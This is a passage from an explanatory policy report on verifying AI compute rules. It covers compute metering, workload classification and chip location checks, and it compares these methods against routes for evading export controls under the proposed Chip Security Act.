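Power records showing a high, steady load for 60 days would weaken the first explanation, because a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data usually draws less power than one working hard. The records would suggest that the fleet was busy, but they would not show what the chips were doing. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring raises a false alarm about AI training.

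The provider could also run software that classifies jobs by their use of power, network and memory. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs could be false alarms if large training runs are rare. For example, if 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were large training runs and the software classified 95% of each kind of job correctly, it would flag 9 or 10 of those runs and about 50 other jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

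The engineers who ran the job know how long it lasted and could contradict the second explanation, but their legal protection may be incomplete. Illinois protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only schedules jobs on the cluster may not qualify. The engrossed bill, an earlier text published by the Illinois General Assembly, lets other employees keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law.

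An auditor could compare the declared figure with the model itself. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments the model trains on. For a model with 250 billion parameters, a run of 8 × 10^24 operations covers about 5.3 trillion tokens. If the training logs showed 13.7 trillion, the declaration would be false. To deceive the auditor, a developer would have to alter the logs, invent experiments to account for the bills and get its engineers to tell the same story.

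The case would be harder if the developer owned the chips, because there would be no cloud bill. The utility's records, the chip purchases, the logs and the staff would still be available, but only the utility and the chip seller would be independent of the developer.

With usage metering, each chip signs a total of the work it has done, so a developer could not credibly claim that its chips ran slowly. The totals from the 10,000 chips would add up to about 2 × 10^25 operations, however the developer had labeled its jobs. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could, in theory, have disguised the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 jobs of 10^22 each. The chips' totals would include all 58 jobs.

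After subtracting the declared run from the meter's total, about 1.2 × 10^25 operations would be unaccounted for, and the developer could still offer the second explanation, that they went to experiments. Investigators would have to go back to the logs and the engineers, unless the chips could also attest to each job. But they would know from the meter how many operations were missing, and would not first have to prove that the chips had been busy.

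### Arguments for using chips

O'Gara and colleagues give the main reasons for wanting hardware evidence even where the law is strong. One is that a developer could prove a claim without giving up its secrets. A chip could report only the size of a training run, and an auditor could test a model without receiving its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Illinois rules on note-taking and copying also protect secrets, but they depend on the auditor's discretion. They also let the developer redact what the state sees, so a total signed by the chip could give officials a figure they might otherwise never receive.

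Chip reports could also arrive continuously. In the French example, the run would pass 10^25 operations on the 30th day. The Commission would see this in the daily totals while training was still under way and officials could still ask for safety measures. A yearly audit might come many months after the developer had released the model.

Metering would also reduce the need for honest insiders, since bills and logs prove little if a few loyal people can explain them away. This seems to be the best argument for metering in domestic regulation, because about half of the compute behind the most advanced models has no outside provider.

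The last reason concerns people outside the country. O'Gara and colleagues worry about a race in which each developer or government suspects that its rivals are breaking the rules and fears falling behind if it complies. A French court may convince the French public that a developer told the truth, but it will not necessarily convince the American or Chinese government. Evidence that foreigners could check for themselves might reduce the pressure to race. But they would have to trust the chip, and rival governments are far from doing so.

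O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to develop these features in advance, because changes to chips take years to reach the market. They do not claim that governments need all the features today, and they want governments and developers to be free to decide later whether to use them.

### Arguments against

The first objection is that governments already have legal power over the people who hold the information regulators need. The French developer could hide its run only until someone with the power to demand its logs did so. Ansari concludes that regulators can apply laws like the EU's with existing tools, mainly cloud records, customer checks and workload classification. He also advises governments not to write laws that depend on immature technology, because unenforceable mandates damage a regulator's credibility.

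Ansari's paper is not entirely consistent. He lists workload attestation and compute licensing among the tools best suited to domestic regulation and describes the whole list as deployable now or soon, but elsewhere he rates workload attestation and hardware-based licensing as still requiring research and development. The argument for relying on existing tools is sound for cloud records and customer checks, but weaker for developers with their own clusters, whom Ansari acknowledges that cloud-based methods miss.

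Governments sometimes require measuring devices in machines that they could inspect in person. Trucks in the EU carry tachographs, which record driving time, because there are too many drivers for officials to follow and little else records how long each has driven. By contrast, AI regulators have only a handful of large developers to watch, and each training run leaves bills and logs and has dozens of witnesses.

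The second objection is cost. Buyers who never train a large model would also pay for a feature built into every chip. If it added 1% to the price of 4 million chips a year at $25,000 each, buyers would pay $1 billion a year. That would employ 4,000 auditors at $250,000 each, far more than needed to monitor a few developers. The comparison is reasonable for new security hardware whose only purpose is to enforce a domestic threshold, but it is unfair to simpler forms of metering, since signing readings from counters that the H100 already has would cost much less.

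Metering can also intrude on lawful users. O'Gara and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Ansari adds that large AI companies could influence the controls and use them against smaller rivals. An audit law limited to companies with over $500 million in revenue avoids much of this because it does not apply to universities or startups.

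The third objection is that the number of operations is a poor measure of much that lawmakers care about. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. A meter would count those operations, but there would be too few to distinguish from ordinary work.

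A developer could also train a large "teacher" model, keep it private and use its output to train a smaller one for sale, a method called distillation. The Illinois definition adds fine-tuning and other material changes to a model's total but does not mention distillation, so the smaller model might fall below the threshold while the teacher remained above it. Even with a perfect meter, legislators would have to decide whether the law should count the two models together.

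A modest version of metering answers some of these objections. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic use where providers cooperate, and reserving sealed devices for cases that need stronger assurance. A domestic cheater would probably be a company and would mostly try to alter software, and he thinks signed firmware and secure startup could in principle stop such attacks. A government could require counter reports only from developers that train very large models, and could punish tampering as it punishes false accounting.

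A register of large holders would also close part of the gap without any chip feature. The 2023 executive order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 101,000 H100s. The French developer's 10,000 would have been about a tenth of that, so a European rule would need a much lower threshold. But a developer on the register could no longer avoid scrutiny by deciding that its model was too small.

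### Which duties a chip could verify

The state laws ask for much more than a compute figure, and a chip could help with only some of it:

| Duty | What a chip could show | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Report models above a compute threshold | Total operations, and perhaps which chips worked together | Deciding which operations count toward which model |
| Test a model for catastrophic risks | That a given model produced a given score on a given test | Judging whether it was the right test |
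| Disclose a substantially changed model | That the files differ from those tested earlier | Judging whether the change is substantial |
| Secure unreleased model weights | That links between chips are encrypted | Checking passwords, staff access and backups |
| Report serious incidents on time | Almost nothing | Learning of the incident and assessing the harm |
| Follow a published safety framework | Almost nothing | Reviewing decisions, staff and internal controls |
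| Protect whistleblowers | Nothing | Interviews and court cases |

Only the first duty is mainly about computation. The Illinois auditor has to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and given senior staff enough authority to do the work. Those questions are about how the company behaves, and the evidence is in its meetings, messages and decisions to release a model.

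Beyond the threshold, a chip might add most to the testing duty. A developer could run an official test on one version of a model and release another. If the chip signed a hash of the version tested, an auditor could compare that hash with the released model and detect a substitution that the published test score would not reveal. But the developer would still choose which tests to run, and could run the same one 20 times and present only the best result.

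## Which method catches which evasion route, and at what cost

A domestic regulator can usually demand any evidence it lacks, but BIS has to decide in advance which methods to pay for abroad. None of the six methods covers all eight evasion routes.

### Eight routes against six methods

In the table, "detects" means a method working as intended would normally expose a company's breach. "Hints" means it would give officials a reason to look, although the evidence could also have an innocent explanation. "Misses" means the evidence would look the same with or without a breach. The ratings are judgments, because researchers have measured very few of these detection rates.

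| Evasion route | Sales records | Remote identity and location checks | Chip features on use | Inspections | Power and satellite monitoring | Cloud oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion after sale | Hints | Detects | Hints | Detects | Hints | Misses |
| Front companies | Hints | Hints | Misses | Hints | Hints | Misses |
| Remote rental | Hints | Misses | Misses | Hints | Misses | Detects |
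| Privately owned clusters | Hints | Misses | Detects (not yet on sale) | Hints | Hints | Misses |
| Splitting use below a threshold | Misses | Misses | Hints | Misses | Misses | Hints |
| False description of the workload | Misses | Misses | Hints | Hints | Misses | Hints |
| Undeclared sites | Hints | Hints | Misses | Misses | Detects (large sites) | Misses |
| Chips outside the scheme | Hints | Misses | Misses | Detects | Hints | Hints |

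Sales records provide clues to six of the eight evasion routes, more than any other method, but detect none on their own. A record usually becomes proof of evasion only when outside evidence, such as a server count, contradicts it.

Remote location checks detect diversion but completely miss five other evasion routes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* uses this gap to argue against tracking chips at all, which goes too far. The objection is good when the breach depends on who uses the chip. But when smugglers move chips to China, the breach depends on where the chips are, which location checks can detect.

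The location check is rated "hints" for front companies because it detects nothing until the chips leave the country. A front company that keeps its chips where it promised would pass every time. Satellite images can also hint at a front company by showing that the declared address has no building that could house the equipment.

Inspections detect chips outside the scheme only if the chips are at declared sites. They miss jobs split across sites, since a visit to one site shows only that site's share.

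Cloud oversight detects remote rental if the customer gives its true name and owner. If a Chinese company rents through an intermediary, "hints" would be a fairer rating. The "detects" rating for chip features in privately owned clusters depends on signed usage meters, which chips on sale today lack, so the rating for those chips is effectively "misses".

Four routes are therefore poorly covered in practice:

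- False description of the workload draws three hints, but all three rest largely on logs, declarations or certificates that the operator supplies, so one consistent lie could defeat them together.
- Splitting use among unrelated providers leaves each provider with an innocent-looking fraction.
- Privately owned clusters will have no independent meter for years, even if development starts now.
- Undeclared sites below about 10 megawatts look like ordinary commercial buildings from above.

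Strengthening one method may also shift evasion to another route. Better location checks, for example, could push some buyers from smuggling chips back toward renting compute. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not establish which route matters most, because it leaves out rented compute.

### CSET's comparison of location methods

The most thorough comparison of costs covers only the question of where a chip is. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's CSET published *Tracking AI Chips* in September 2026, and Feldgoise explained its findings to Tavenner the following month. They compared five groups of methods:

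- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site;
- mail-in inspections, in which the holder sends hardware away for examination;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, the software that companies use to keep track of their equipment;
- geolocation mechanisms, which rely on GPS satellites, on the networks a chip connects to, or on the delay in its replies.

CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

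If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on customers to enter a chip's location, it is closer to an inventory management tool than to a delay-based check, and CSET's criteria would probably rule it out as a sole method.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario.

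Other published figures suggest why. Grunewald's inspection estimate allows six months to notice a diversion, and officials who wanted an answer sooner would have to send inspectors more often:

| Time allowed for a 95% chance of detection | Visits a month per million chips | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 70 | $2.5 million |
| Three months | 140 | $5 million |
| One month | 420 | $15.1 million |

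A landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to Transformer's report, and that would hardly change with the time allowed for checks, because a chip can reply every day. On these figures, inspections with a six-month window cost about as much as the cheapest network, while those with a one-month window cost more than the most expensive one. Inspection costs also rise with the number of chips. At the six-month rate, inspecting 5 million chips would cost $12.5 million, whereas the landmarks could serve them all with little extra equipment.

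Inspections look more favorable in Grunewald's calculation than in CSET's simulations, possibly because Grunewald assumes cheap private auditors. The calculation also leaves out the staff who would follow up on missing replies.

CSET's result compares chips found per dollar, and the method that finds more per dollar may not find more in total. An authority with money to spare might want inspections for the cases that a remote check cannot settle. All ten million runs also used one model, so a mistaken assumption in it, for example about how secure a chip's key is, would affect every run.

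Feldgoise says that delay-based checks have serious limitations, and he recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially for follow-up enforcement. He expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but he says it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. The simulations compare the chips each method finds, so they don't show how much smuggling a check would prevent.

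### What a requirement would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for Congress. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the bill as approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. That would total $12 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. CBO expects fines and other mandatory spending to change the deficit by less than $500,000.

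The ten employees would write the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. CBO does not list site visits or inquiries about missing chips among their tasks. At the present pace of checks, Grunewald's visits for a million chips would take about six more officers. If private auditors made the visits instead, BIS would need staff to supervise them.

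CBO does not estimate what the security mechanisms would cost chipmakers. Federal budget law requires it to estimate the cost of new mandates on private companies, and CBO does not treat a condition on an export license as a mandate, since nobody is entitled to a license. That reasoning fits licensed sales better than exports that need no license, which the bill would also cover. CBO does count the duty to provide information on request as a mandate. It expects companies to have that information already and the total cost to be below the legal reporting threshold of $214 million a year.

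Other sources disagree about the size of the industry's costs, partly because they count different things. Grunewald calls the compliance cost of export audits negligible for AI chips, and his figures support this. An audit program costing $2.5 million a year per million chips adds $2.50 a year to the cost of a $25,000 chip, or 0.01% of its price. Even the most expensive landmark network would add $12.50 per chip if a million chips shared it.

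Chipmakers worry more about lost sales. Industry executives say mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to gain. They give no estimate there, but the losses could be much larger than the cost of the checks. If a buyer of 10,000 chips chose another supplier because of tracking, the seller would lose $250 million in revenue, as much as the most expensive landmark network would cost over 20 years. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that Nvidia's own requirement for foreign cloud companies could ease some of lawmakers' concerns. Nvidia would then have accepted part of the cost before any law required it.

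### The Chip Security Act's menu

Congress is close to ordering the Commerce Department to make a comparison like CSET's and to turn the answer into a rule. When lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, they had already chosen the method. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on every covered chip. The later text replaced that single method with a menu. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan Republican offered to the House defense bill in June, lists four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

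- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a country of concern.

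The bill's "attestations" are promises by a company rather than signed replies from a chip. An American company that makes one must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.

Commerce could vary the mechanism by region and company. It might accept a statement from an American cloud company running its own data center in Ireland but demand location checks from a new neocloud in Malaysia. If the operator in the running example had no American parent, it would have to either persuade Commerce that it was reliable or submit to audits or location checks. CSET's criteria suggest that a company statement is the weakest option, because it relies on the firm's honesty. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), MIT Technology Review considers the chip's signal the hardest option to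 evade.

The deadlines run from the day the president signs the bill. If that were 31 December 2026, they would fall as follows:

| Deadline | What Commerce would have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| On enactment | Begin comparing possible mechanisms and their costs | 31 December 2026 |
| 210 days | Report to Congress with its recommended mechanisms | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules for comment | 27 September 2027 |
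| One year | Issue the final rule and require mechanisms on exported chips | 31 December 2027 |
| Two years, then annually for three more | Assess whether the mechanisms need strengthening | From 31 December 2028 |

The requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the report due after 210 days. Commerce must recommend mechanisms that detect smuggling effectively, are technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserve the United States' technological lead. It can also recommend looser export limits for chips that carry the mechanisms, which would benefit chipmakers.

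In the later assessments, Commerce must estimate how each stronger method would affect a chip's performance, whether it would create new security weaknesses, and what it would cost someone to defeat it at scale. The cost of defeating a method matters as much as its price, because a check that costs $5 a chip to run is poor value if a smuggler can beat it for $10, and good value if beating it costs more than the chip is worth. If Commerce then decided that stronger mechanisms were appropriate, it would have up to two years after finishing the assessment to require them.

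Several limits on the requirement weaken the law as a tool against the eight routes:

- It concerns diversion to countries of concern. The initial study must look for ways to tell whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the binding rule drops access, so remote rental falls outside it.
- It applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad. If the licensed fleet had already shipped before the rule took effect, the rule would reach its 10,000 chips only if they changed hands or moved again.
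- It does not apply to chips in the United States, to chips that are not meant for AI data centers, or to a foundry that makes chips to another company's design.
- Commerce can waive any part of it after giving Congress 30 days' notice. To do so, it must find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers have not dealt with foreign chips outside the scheme.

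Supporters and critics have argued over whether the Act would put a remote off-switch in American chips. The Act states that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that stops a chip working outside a set area), or location technology that needs physical changes to the hardware. This is weaker than the explicit ban on backdoors and kill switches that the CAIS Action Fund says the Act contains. The same clause also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law untouched, so a company worried about off-switches would have to rely partly on how Commerce used those powers.

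Even without such a ban, the Act would give BIS no way to disable chips it found in the wrong place. Infobae reports that Representative Foster, the co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced processor and require each processor to verify its license before connecting. That bill would introduce renewable licenses, which most researchers still consider unfinished.

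The Act has moved faster as part of the annual defense bill than it did alone. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, relayed a report that the Senate would include the Act in a package of amendments to the bill. By November it was in the Senate's version, though The Korea Times reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Eastland's sources described only small changes, so the June text is probably a good guide to the final one.

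Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. It has dropped chip measures at a late stage before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led a lobbying effort that removed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. Eastland notes that the new bills have now survived the stage at which the administration usually lobbies for final changes. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, also has provisions against Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, which would cover part of what the Chip Security Act leaves out.

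### What a location check adds

The case for paying for several methods is that one may catch what another misses. A simple calculation shows how much, using invented figures. Suppose that sales records have a 0.3 chance of exposing a diversion scheme, inspections 0.6 and a location check 0.8. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is:

combined chance = 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.944

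Without the location check it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. Where the host state bars inspectors, their factor drops out of both sums:

| | Inspectors admitted | Inspectors barred |
|---|---|---|
| Without a location check | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| With a location check | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Schemes missed out of 100, without the check | 28 | 70 |
| Schemes missed out of 100, with the check | 6 | 14 |

The location check cuts missed schemes to a fifth in both columns, but it catches 22 more schemes per 100 where inspectors can enter and 56 more where they cannot. On these figures, BIS would gain the most from location checks in countries that keep its officers out.

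That conclusion depends on the location check working equally well in both kinds of country, which is doubtful. A state that bars inspectors may also keep the chips offline. If the location check's chance of detection fell to 0.2 there, the combined chance would be 0.44, only a modest improvement on 0.30.

The other weak point is that multiplying the chances assumes a scheme that fools one method is no more likely than any other to fool the next. A careful smuggler probably forges the paperwork, prepares the building for visitors and plans for the chips' replies. In the worst case consistent with the same three figures, every scheme that beats the location check (one in five) also beats the inspectors and the records. The combined chance of detection is then 0.8, the same as for the location check alone, and the number of missed schemes rises from 6 in 100 to 20 in 100.

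All three methods can also fail together if they rely on the seller's delivery list. Inspectors pick chips from that list, and a registry might take its entries from it too. If an employee of the seller left 2,000 chips off the list, the records would balance, inspectors would find every chip they looked for, and nobody would expect a reply from the missing ones. The alleged Super Micro scheme makes this more plausible. If a quarter of schemes had such help and went unnoticed, and the rest faced the 0.944 chance of detection, the average chance would be 0.71, slightly worse than records and inspections alone would achieve if they were independent.

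An authority can reduce this risk by taking the list from a different source, such as a registry built from the chipmaker's certificates, which would include chips that a server maker had left out. The smuggler would then need help at two companies. Choosing inspectors whom the seller does not pay has a similar effect.

Combining methods also increases false alarms. If each of the three independently flags one honest operator in 20, the chance that an honest operator is flagged at least once is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 14%. Among 1,000 operators, 20 of them smugglers, officials would correctly flag about 19 and wrongly flag about 140. They would have to investigate all 159, and CBO's ten new employees already have other work.
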